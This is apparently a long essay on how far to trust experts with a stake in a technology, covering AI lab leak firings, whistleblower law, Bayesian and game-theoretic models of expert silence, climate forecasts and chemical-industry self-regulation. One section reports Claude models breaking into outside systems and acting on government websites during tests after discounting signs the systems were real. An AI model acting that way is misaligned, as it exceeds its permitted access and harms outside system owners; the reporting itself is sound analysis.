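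According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly looked through the phones of three safety researchers and discovered that they had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, with messages set to delete automatically. Greenblatt then worked for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

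The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. Disappearing messages would help hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and they also delete records that might clear an innocent person. OpenAI would have reason to punish leaks even if it welcomed criticism, because it has valuable designs to protect from competitors. A fairer test of its motives would be whether it punishes employees just as severely for leaking flattering information.

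In 2024, OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov and the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said that the leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

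Safety researchers often need to consult outsiders, and the dispute in both years was partly about when consultation counts as leaking. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and they asked it to clarify how employees may work with outside groups. Vague rules can discourage more speech than strict ones, because cautious people will avoid anything that might be forbidden. The letter warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. It also says that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, so speaking up had evidently been common before.

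### When companies disclose their own failures

AI companies also publish findings that embarrass them. In September 2026 Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted signs that the systems were real, though it could have blamed the whole problem on the connection error. In October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

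These reports are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't suppress everything unflattering, but they were not purely voluntary. The intrusions affected other people's systems, and the owners might have discovered and announced them first. Anthropic also had reason to expect questions, because it disclosed its first cases on 30 July, the same month that OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach. The incidents also supported Anthropic's policy position. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed further breaches in the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development.

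The disclosures could also be slow. One action in the October report involved a Philadelphia police website and took place in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* of October 2026. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a delay came from poor monitoring and how much from reluctance to disclose.

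OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach itself and brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. But it may have been less open about what its managers knew and decided. In a letter to Altman dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats, relying on The New York Times, wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

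### Withholding findings for security

Sometimes a company has a good reason to keep a finding secret. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The agency wanted only a small team to continue the work, in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

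Concern for image doesn't explain this secrecy well. Finding a flaw that human experts have missed is impressive, so a company that cared only about its image would want to publish the details. In July, Anthropic did publish an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that nobody had yet deployed, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. A company concerned with security would publish a flaw that can't hurt users and restrict findings that might help attackers. The companies still get some of the credit, though, because people know they found something.

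The companies also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but hardly anyone outside the companies can check that. Employees who disagreed could not explain why without revealing the secret findings. The government at least knows about the findings, so the companies are not the only ones able to judge this.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She has an interest in defending her field, but she also gave a reason that doesn't depend on that interest, that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

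### Self-censorship

Researchers may also keep quiet without anyone telling them to. This leaves no edited draft or dismissal letter, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of academics. In 2023 Cory Clark and colleagues argued in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that scientists often suppress findings to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. They cited a survey of American university teachers in which 25 percent said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. Thirty-four percent said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research.

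A year later, Clark and another group published *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, a survey of 470 professors about ten controversial conclusions. Professors who were more confident that a conclusion was true reported censoring themselves more about it, which could make the profession look more united against these conclusions than it is. Tenured professors censored themselves as much as untenured ones and were just as afraid of the consequences, so job security alone may not make people candid.

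These findings may not carry over to AI companies, because they concern controversial conclusions about subjects such as sex differences, and psychologists mainly have to fear other academics. The bias could also differ in direction within one company. A product manager might hesitate to call a model dangerous, while someone on a safety team might hesitate to say a danger is exaggerated. Researchers could anonymously survey AI company staff about whether they have kept either opinion to themselves.

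### Whistleblower law

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private employees. Federal law protects government workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it generally protects private workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. California's SB 53 goes further for AI, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects safety warnings only when the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who warned that a model would break into one company's servers might not be protected.

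Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to employees of AI companies and stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed these protections when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

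Even with a good law, employees would have trouble proving why they were fired. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, argue that it is almost impossible to prove such a dismissal was retaliation, but it can be just as hard for an honest employer to prove that it wasn't.

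Grassley's bill and SB 53 might not have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October either. Both mainly cover reports to the authorities or within the company, but Korbak and Balesni's accounts concern their work with outside experts. In their letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

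## How much weight to give an interested expert's warning or reassurance

Whistleblower laws can make it safer for researchers to speak, but listeners still have to decide how much to believe. Nearly everyone who knows enough about a technology to judge its dangers has some stake in it, so ignoring all interested experts would leave hardly anyone to ask. It makes more sense to listen and adjust for their interest. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how large the adjustment should be.

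### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to update a probability given new evidence. Evidence supports a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false, and the larger the ratio of those two probabilities, the stronger the support.

Suppose that of 1,000 new techniques, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Before anyone comments on a technique, there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. All the numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

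Suppose that the researchers who understand these techniques are neutral. They warn about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, about 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so after a warning the chance of danger is 90 in 180, or 50 percent. The researchers keep quiet about 10 dangerous techniques and 810 safe ones, so their silence lowers the chance to 10 in 820, or 1.2 percent. (Calling a technique safe counts as silence here.)

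Suppose that researchers want to protect their field's image. When the danger is a core risk, meaning that acting on it would restrict the field's main research, they warn only if the evidence is overwhelming, as it is for 30 percent of dangerous techniques and 1 percent of safe ones. Warning about a separable risk, which a narrow ban could remove, makes them look responsible, so they warn about 95 percent of dangerous techniques and 50 percent of safe ones.

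| Researchers | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Guarding their image on a core risk | 30 | 9 | 77% | 7.3% |
| Guarding their image on a separable risk | 95 | 450 | 17% | 1.1% |

When researchers have reason to keep quiet, their warnings are stronger evidence than a neutral expert's, but their silence offers little reassurance, lowering the chance of danger only from 10 percent to 7.3. The reverse holds when they have reason to speak up, so their warnings are weak evidence and their silence is very reassuring. The worst mistake is probably to treat silence about a core risk as if it came from neutral experts. A listener who did so would put the chance of danger at 1.2 percent when it was really six times as high.

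The result about silence is more reliable than the result about warnings. A reluctant field's warning is especially strong evidence only if reluctance prevents a larger share of false alarms than of correct warnings. If researchers withheld two-thirds of all their warnings, right or wrong, a warning from them would mean a 50 percent chance of danger, the same as a warning from neutral researchers. If they gave no warning, the chance would still be about 7 percent.

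Counting how many researchers keep quiet doesn't fix the problem either. If ten guarded researchers each decided independently to keep quiet, the chance of danger would fall to about 0.3 percent. But if they all keep quiet to protect the same field, the other nine may add almost no evidence of safety to the first one's silence.

### How honest advisers lose their voice

The researchers in this example behave the same way whatever their listeners think of them. Real experts know that people will judge their motives, so some change what they say. Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that concern about being judged can silence even an adviser who wants only good decisions.

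Morris, an economist, built on an argument by Glenn Loury. In a community that shuns people for saying certain things, loyal members avoid saying them, so anyone who does say them is more likely to be disloyal. As Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, later put it, a candid speaker risks "not only being refuted but being classified". Morris's main example was a social scientist who opposes affirmative action for good reasons but fears that people will take her for a racist. His model applies just as well to technological risk:

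1. An adviser privately learns something about whether a technique is dangerous. Her information is usually right but not always, and she can't prove what she learned.
2. She may be honest and want the same thing as the official she advises, or she may be an alarmist who wants restrictions whatever the facts. The official doesn't know which.
3. She calls the technique dangerous or safe, the official decides how strictly to regulate it, and then everyone finds out the truth.
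4. The official revises his opinion of her, and she advises him once more on an unrelated question.

Morris solved the model backwards. In the last round, advisers no longer have a reason to protect their reputations, so an honest adviser tells the truth and an alarmist always warns. The official takes a warning more seriously if he thinks the adviser is honest, so both kinds of adviser want to start that round with a reputation for honesty.

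In the first round, alarmists warn more often than honest advisers, so any warning, even a correct one, makes the adviser look more like an alarmist. Suppose the official initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that the adviser is honest. Honest advisers report truthfully and are right three times in four, while alarmists always warn. By Morris's formulas, a correct warning lowers the chance that the adviser is honest to 43 percent, and a wrong one lowers it to 20 percent. Saying "safe" raises it to 100 percent, even if the technique then proves dangerous, because no alarmist would have said that.

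An honest adviser who warns of a danger looks more like an alarmist and loses influence over later decisions. If those decisions matter enough to her, she will say "safe" instead. But once officials realize that honest advisers say "safe" whether or not they see a danger, they learn less from hearing it. Alarmists also gain less from warning, since nobody believes them, so they start saying "safe" too. Honest advisers can then no longer show that they aren't alarmists, and what advisers say has no connection with what they know. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

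Morris proved that advice becomes worthless in this way only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones. An adviser who cares only about outcomes should still warn of a possible catastrophe, because no future advice would be worth more. But real researchers can also lose jobs and friends, so they may keep quiet even when the stakes are high. Attention to motives also gives alarmists a reason to moderate their claims and can help listeners learn whom to trust. Morris found that its overall effect could be good or bad.

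### Seeming alarmist and seeming bought

AI researchers who remembered the AI winters had a reason to fear seeming alarmist. If Morris is right, some of them might have played down a danger so that people would listen to them about other things.

Fear of seeming bought works in the opposite direction from fear of seeming alarmist, and it is harder to document. The biased adviser in this case is a company's paid expert who always says "safe", so saying "safe" damages a scientist's reputation. An honest scientist who thinks people exaggerate a danger may then keep quiet, and the public will hear too many warnings. Fear of seeming bought can also suppress a warning. Terence Tao supported the Royal Society Fellows' letter about AI but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

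Many AI researchers could face both fears. Morris noted that if advisers might be biased in either direction, and can choose among more than two messages, they will tend to choose a message in the middle. So a researcher who says a risk "deserves further study" may privately think it is terrifying, or may think it is nonsense.

Outspoken experts aren't necessarily sincere. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) showed that an unbiased expert may take an unpopular position for the sake of reputation.

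One remedy is to hide who said what. In Morris's model, the honest adviser has no reason to lie if the person she advises next can't see what she said before. Anonymous surveys of researchers have a similar advantage, but they also remove any need for alarmists and company loyalists to moderate their answers.

### How real audiences judge motives

Morris's officials apply Bayes' rule perfectly. Ordinary people are less exact, but they find speakers more credible when they argue against their own interests. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about how much power prosecutors should have. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was about as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

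In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. The speaker's background may have given them a one-sided view, or they may know better but be telling the audience what it wants to hear. Speakers were more persuasive when they contradicted what either bias would predict. Both suspicions have come up in the history of risky research. Robert Pollack thought he would have missed a technique's dangers if he had needed it. Jacob Coxon accused AI executives of seeing the danger and toning it down for the press.

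However, people don't always keep a speaker's motives in mind. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people identical messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more minds at first, but most of the difference had gone a month later, probably because people remembered what they had read but forgot who wrote it. Later researchers could reproduce this "sleeper effect" only under some conditions. If it does occur outside the laboratory, telling readers once that an expert has a stake won't protect them for long.

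People also pay more attention to the speaker when they care less about the subject. Chaiken (1980) found that people with little at stake relied on how likeable the speaker was, while those who expected the issue to affect them relied on the arguments. Most people have little reason to study the details of virology or machine learning, so they will probably judge warnings about these fields largely by who gives them.

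Scientists may overestimate how much credibility they would lose by speaking out. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the study, published in 2017, had 1,235 participants. Wilson's credibility fell only when he supported building new nuclear power plants, and not when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or made one other specific recommendation.

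One post by an unfamiliar scientist can't show what years of campaigning would do to a reputation, and Wilson had no obvious financial interest in what he recommended. The experiment also left out scientists' colleagues, whose judgment they may fear most. Kotcher told Eos, in *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, that scientific institutions put "a lot of normative pressure" on members to avoid anything like advocacy. A researcher could keep the public's trust and still lose the respect of colleagues who review grant applications.

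In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues looked more directly at how readers perceived scientists' motives, using posts about flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Recommending a solution raised a scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The result depended heavily on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or persuade it.

### What happened to climate scientists' forecasts

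To use Bayes' rule with real numbers, people would need to know how often a field's past warnings and reassurances were right. Climate science has one of the easier records to check, because its researchers have published numerical forecasts for decades. Sceptics have long accused them of exaggerating to win attention and grants. If the desire for attention and grants were the main influence on their forecasts, the forecasts should have been too alarming.

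In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to make the opposite mistake, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of actual changes with projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. But the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had overestimated the rise in both temperature and sea level.

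Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists about the fear of crying wolf. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused them of spreading panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports. This is only one scientist's impression of his colleagues, but Morris's model would predict this kind of gap between private and public opinion.

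Scientists resist dramatic ideas even when the subject isn't political, so outside attacks can't fully explain their caution. Geologists, for example, were slow to accept that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. Brysse and colleagues, who gave this example, thought that scientists value restraint for its own sake and therefore demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions. A scientist with that habit may understate a danger without trying to protect the field.

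Their other main example was the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. It did not try to forecast how the flow of ice into the sea might speed up, because the available models could not reproduce changes researchers were already observing. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several scientists who worked on the IPCC report said they had made the best judgement they could with the evidence they had.

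One climate scientist, writing on RealClimate (2019), was "unconvinced" that the ozone and ice-sheet cases revealed a fear of drama, and thought they showed a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning. That explanation is plausible, but it may not help the public much, because leaving out a process that would mostly add to sea level makes the total too low whatever the reason.

Later checks suggest that any bias is smaller than these examples imply. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. According to NASA, 10 closely matched observed temperatures, rising to 14 after the team corrected for differences between expected and actual emissions. In 1996 the IPCC projected almost 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over the next 30 years, and about 9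 occurred, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. That match was partly luck, because the IPCC underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres and so must have overestimated something else. More recent regional projections instead tend to overestimate the rise from melting ice and other added water, according to Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*.

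If climate scientists hid their fears from one another, they would think their peers were more optimistic than they are. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* by asking 211 IPCC authors for their own forecasts and for their guesses about their peers' forecasts. The median forecast for peak warming by 2100 was 2.7°C, and so was the median guess about peers. Respondents slightly overestimated how soon their peers expected the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions, guessing 2070 when the median forecast was 2075. Wynes and colleagues called this "weak evidence" that scientists hold back alarming predictions.

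The most recent challenge to the idea that climate scientists err on the side of least drama concerns the short summaries that politicians and journalists read. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's technical summaries, its summaries for policymakers, and newspapers. The policymakers' summaries leaned towards the severe end of the technical evidence, and newspapers leaned further, though both stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, puts the shift in the policymakers' summaries at 4 to 13 percent of the largest possible shift, and argues that this refutes the idea of least drama.

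The two findings are compatible because Galiani and colleagues compared a summary with its source, while Brysse and colleagues compared forecasts with events. Scientists could underestimate a danger in the technical text and then emphasize the worse half of their range in the summary. Governments also help write the policymakers' summaries, so the shift in emphasis doesn't show what scientists would have written by themselves.

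Climate scientists' record supports trusting their central forecasts but being more cautious about their reassurances on extremes they can't yet model. AI researchers have no comparable record for catastrophic risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that they produce consensus reports modelled on the IPCC's, but concedes that a focus on consensus may "exclude or downplay more extreme possibilities". The summary of the 2009 panel on AI's long-term future, for example, left out David McAllester's more dramatic forecast.

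### Is it a fallacy to consider motives?

An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of what the person has said. Someone might object that adjusting for experts' motives makes the same mistake in a more sophisticated way, since a virologist with a grant can still be right about viruses.

The objection is correct about arguments that listeners can check. Richard Smalley's claim that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit is equally good or bad whoever makes it, and Eric Drexler could answer it without mentioning Smalley's interests. But when Smalley told the public that there would "be no such monster", most people could not assess the chemistry and had to rely on his testimony. The value of testimony depends on whether the witness is informed and honest, which is why courts let lawyers ask witnesses about their financial interests. Morris's model likewise applies only to information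 that an adviser can't prove. If she could prove what she knew, concern for her reputation would encourage her to tell the truth.

Many expert statements combine arguments that readers can check with judgments they have to take on trust. Readers can check Ron Fouchier's multiplication of the risk of an outbreak, but two of his largest reductions rested on his own assumptions, and his interest in the research matters when judging those. An argument can also be correct in what it states but leave out something important. By Richard Goldstein's account, the experts behind the foot-and-mouth proposal never told the NIH's committee about the 1978 outbreak. Checking what they said would not have revealed the omission, but knowing that they had a stake in the decision would have been a reason to ask what else had happened.

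Considering an expert's motives is unfair when the only evidence for them is her conclusion. Suppose a critic says that a researcher must be protecting the field because she calls it safe, and then dismisses her reassurance because she is protecting the field. The critic has reasoned in a circle and learned nothing about her or the risk. Evidence of a motive has to come from somewhere else, such as a patent, a grant or an email.

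A biased expert's reassurance does not show that the opposite is true. In the worked example, silence from researchers protecting their field's reputation still slightly lowered the estimated probability that a technique was dangerous. Silence could raise that estimate only if the researchers warned about safe techniques more often than about dangerous ones.

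## Whether self-regulation for the sake of reputation reduces harm

Judging a warning correctly makes people safer only if somebody acts on it. Fields that fear for their reputation often offer to regulate themselves, as biologists did when they drafted their guidelines at Asilomar. The chemical industry provides better evidence of whether self-regulation prevents harm than recombinant DNA research does, because chemical factories pollute every year and American law requires them to report how much.

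### Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a company could not escape blame by being careful.

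In October 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a mandatory programme for its members with six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures a company should have, but not how much it should cut pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to comply.

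King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of that size normally emits in its branch of the industry.

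Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though this test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully. The safest conclusion is that joining did not speed up improvement.

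The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. It also improved faster after 1990 than before, but the companies outside the programme accounted for this acceleration. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have turned campaigners' and regulators' attention towards these companies. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

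King and Lenox thought some companies had joined to hide their carelessness, since membership made careful and careless companies look alike. They also contrasted the industry with a fishing community, which has to leave fish in the water to preserve its fishery. A trade association can instead protect its members' reputation by "working to influence perception rather than the problem itself".

### What the programme did for share prices

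Responsible Care does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For five days after each accident, they tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, out of a sample of 735, and compared them with their normal movement.

| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
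|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

The programme reduced the damage to other companies when an accident happened at a member's plant. But members' own shares were no better protected than those of companies that had stayed out. Joining therefore benefited the whole industry, which makes it harder to explain why companies joined.

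Barnett and King favor communication as the explanation for the smaller losses. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him. But Barnett and King did not measure these efforts. They inferred their explanation from the timing and from which accidents did less damage. They checked whether people were forgetting Bhopal and found no sign of it, but other changes in the 1990s might also explain the smaller losses.

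An investor or a trade association would have called the programme a success, but someone living downwind of a member's plant had little reason to. Neighbours who worried less were not necessarily deceived, because the plants could have become less likely to explode even if they emitted as much as before.

### Pollution and accidents

Two later studies by the same pair of economists found such a split. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using methods meant to correct for the kind of company that chooses to join. Plants owned by members had 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran 2013), which covered the same years, estimated that membership prevented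 about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 percent. The size of this benefit is very uncertain, because a different method put it at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Visibility may explain the difference. An explosion makes the news the same evening and hurts the whole industry, whereas a plant's routine emissions are recorded in a government database that few people read. Companies that want to protect a shared reputation would therefore work harder to prevent explosions than to reduce emissions. But an explosion also damages the company's own equipment and injures its staff, so members had reasons besides reputation to prevent accidents.

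In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalls that after some initial resistance to his and Lenox's findings, the industry's association changed the leadership of its Responsible Care programme, introduced third-party checks and designed a system for disciplining members. He thought these changes had helped. The industry's spokesman, Terry Yosie, also described the new checks to The Duke Chronicle, but he added that the programme had been praised at a UN summit in Johannesburg, which is evidence of its reputation but not of whether its members polluted less.

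Certification became mandatory in 2005, with disappointing results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. Some members may have improved before the deadline, which would hide part of the benefit. Another possible reason is that certifiers mostly check whether a company has the right management system, and a company can have one and still pollute heavily.

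American nuclear operators had a stronger system of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute this success partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But there were far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so the threat of punishment may not be the only reason the institute succeeded.

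### The Cambridge review board

Whereas chemical companies and nuclear operators regulated themselves, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 asked residents with no stake in molecular biology to decide whether recombinant DNA research could continue there. The city manager, James Sullivan, rejected mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the supporters and opponents to spend their time trying to win over everyone else. The Harvard Crimson reported that he had named nine laypeople, though Cambridge Day counts seven. They included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes another member, Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, so he was not entirely neutral.

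The board met twice a week for four months. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The members also visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT and staged a debate between David Baltimore and George Wald.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The city council adopted nearly all its recommendations in February, and even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had led the opposition, voted for them. The ordinance banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. It also required safety training, and laboratory technicians got representatives on the committees overseeing the research, according to the National Library of Medicine. Technicians would probably be the first to fall ill if something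 went wrong, but hardly anyone at Asilomar had spoken for them.

The board claimed an advantage over panels of scientists because its members did not have to worry that universities would lose grants or that researchers would leave. Its report said this "was never an issue in the deliberations". Yet the members arrived at rules close to the scientists' own. One interpretation is that the NIH's rules were reasonable even though people with a stake in the research had shaped them. Another is that the members depended on scientists for their information, and according to Cambridge Day, the side in favour of the research had the more polished argument. Wald, who opposed the research, and the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work.

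Nobody can say whether the extra rules prevented any harm, since laboratories that followed only the NIH's rules had no disasters either. The extra rules did hinder research. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge prohibited work the NIH would allow, and added, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere while they waited for their own laboratory. The city's health commissioner thought that if researchers lacked organisms safe enough for their experiments, this should motivate them to create some.

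Companies later found the rules useful. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge to neighbouring towns that had no rules yet, because in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". By then the city's oversight had almost lapsed, because its biohazards committee had lost too many members to function and the council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. Biogen, the company that most needed public trust, helped the city revive and rewrite the rules, which restored outside oversight. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, and the firm's president sampled water from the sewers and answered questions from city officials.

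### Trade unionists in Britain

In 1976 the British government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included trade unionists representing laboratory workers, employers and people chosen to represent the public, as well as scientists. The NIH's advisory committee, by contrast, began with mostly biomedical researchers. Unlike the NIH guidelines, British law from 1978 also covered private laboratories, which had to notify the authorities before doing genetic manipulation.

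Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* attributes the differences between British and American policy from 1976 to 1978 partly to British unions' concern about hazards at work. After 1978, fear of falling behind other countries overcame the unions' reservations, and the policies became similar again. Having a seat on the committee gave workers influence for a while, but not enough to resist a government and an industry that both wanted looser rules. Unions were also stronger in Britain, so the committee's membership may have reflected their power more than it added to it.

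The American committee later added some outsiders too. One of them, Krimsky, was not a virologist but was still able to tell the committee about the foot-and-mouth outbreak near Plum Island.

### Paying for an assessment of gain-of-function research

Governments can also hire a neutral assessor. After the United States paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments in 2014, the NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to analyse the risks and benefits. Gryphon released a draft in December 2015 and a final version in 2016. It concluded that most of the experiments added little to the danger of the natural viruses, but that a few, such as those that made a bird flu virus more transmissible, could raise the risk of a pandemic.

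Gryphon did not do gain-of-function research, so it had no reputation in virology to defend. But critics objected that the NIH had funded the disputed experiments and was now paying for the assessment of them. A consultant who hopes for more government work has some reason not to embarrass the client, even if nobody asks for a particular answer. Still, Gryphon doesn't appear to have played down the risks, since it singled out as risky the same kind of experiment that had started the controversy.

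A harder problem was the lack of data. Nobody had good records of how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, and a more independent assessor would have lacked them too. Gryphon had to borrow figures from other industries. It mostly estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than a natural one, and avoided saying how often either would escape.

### Safety frameworks at AI companies

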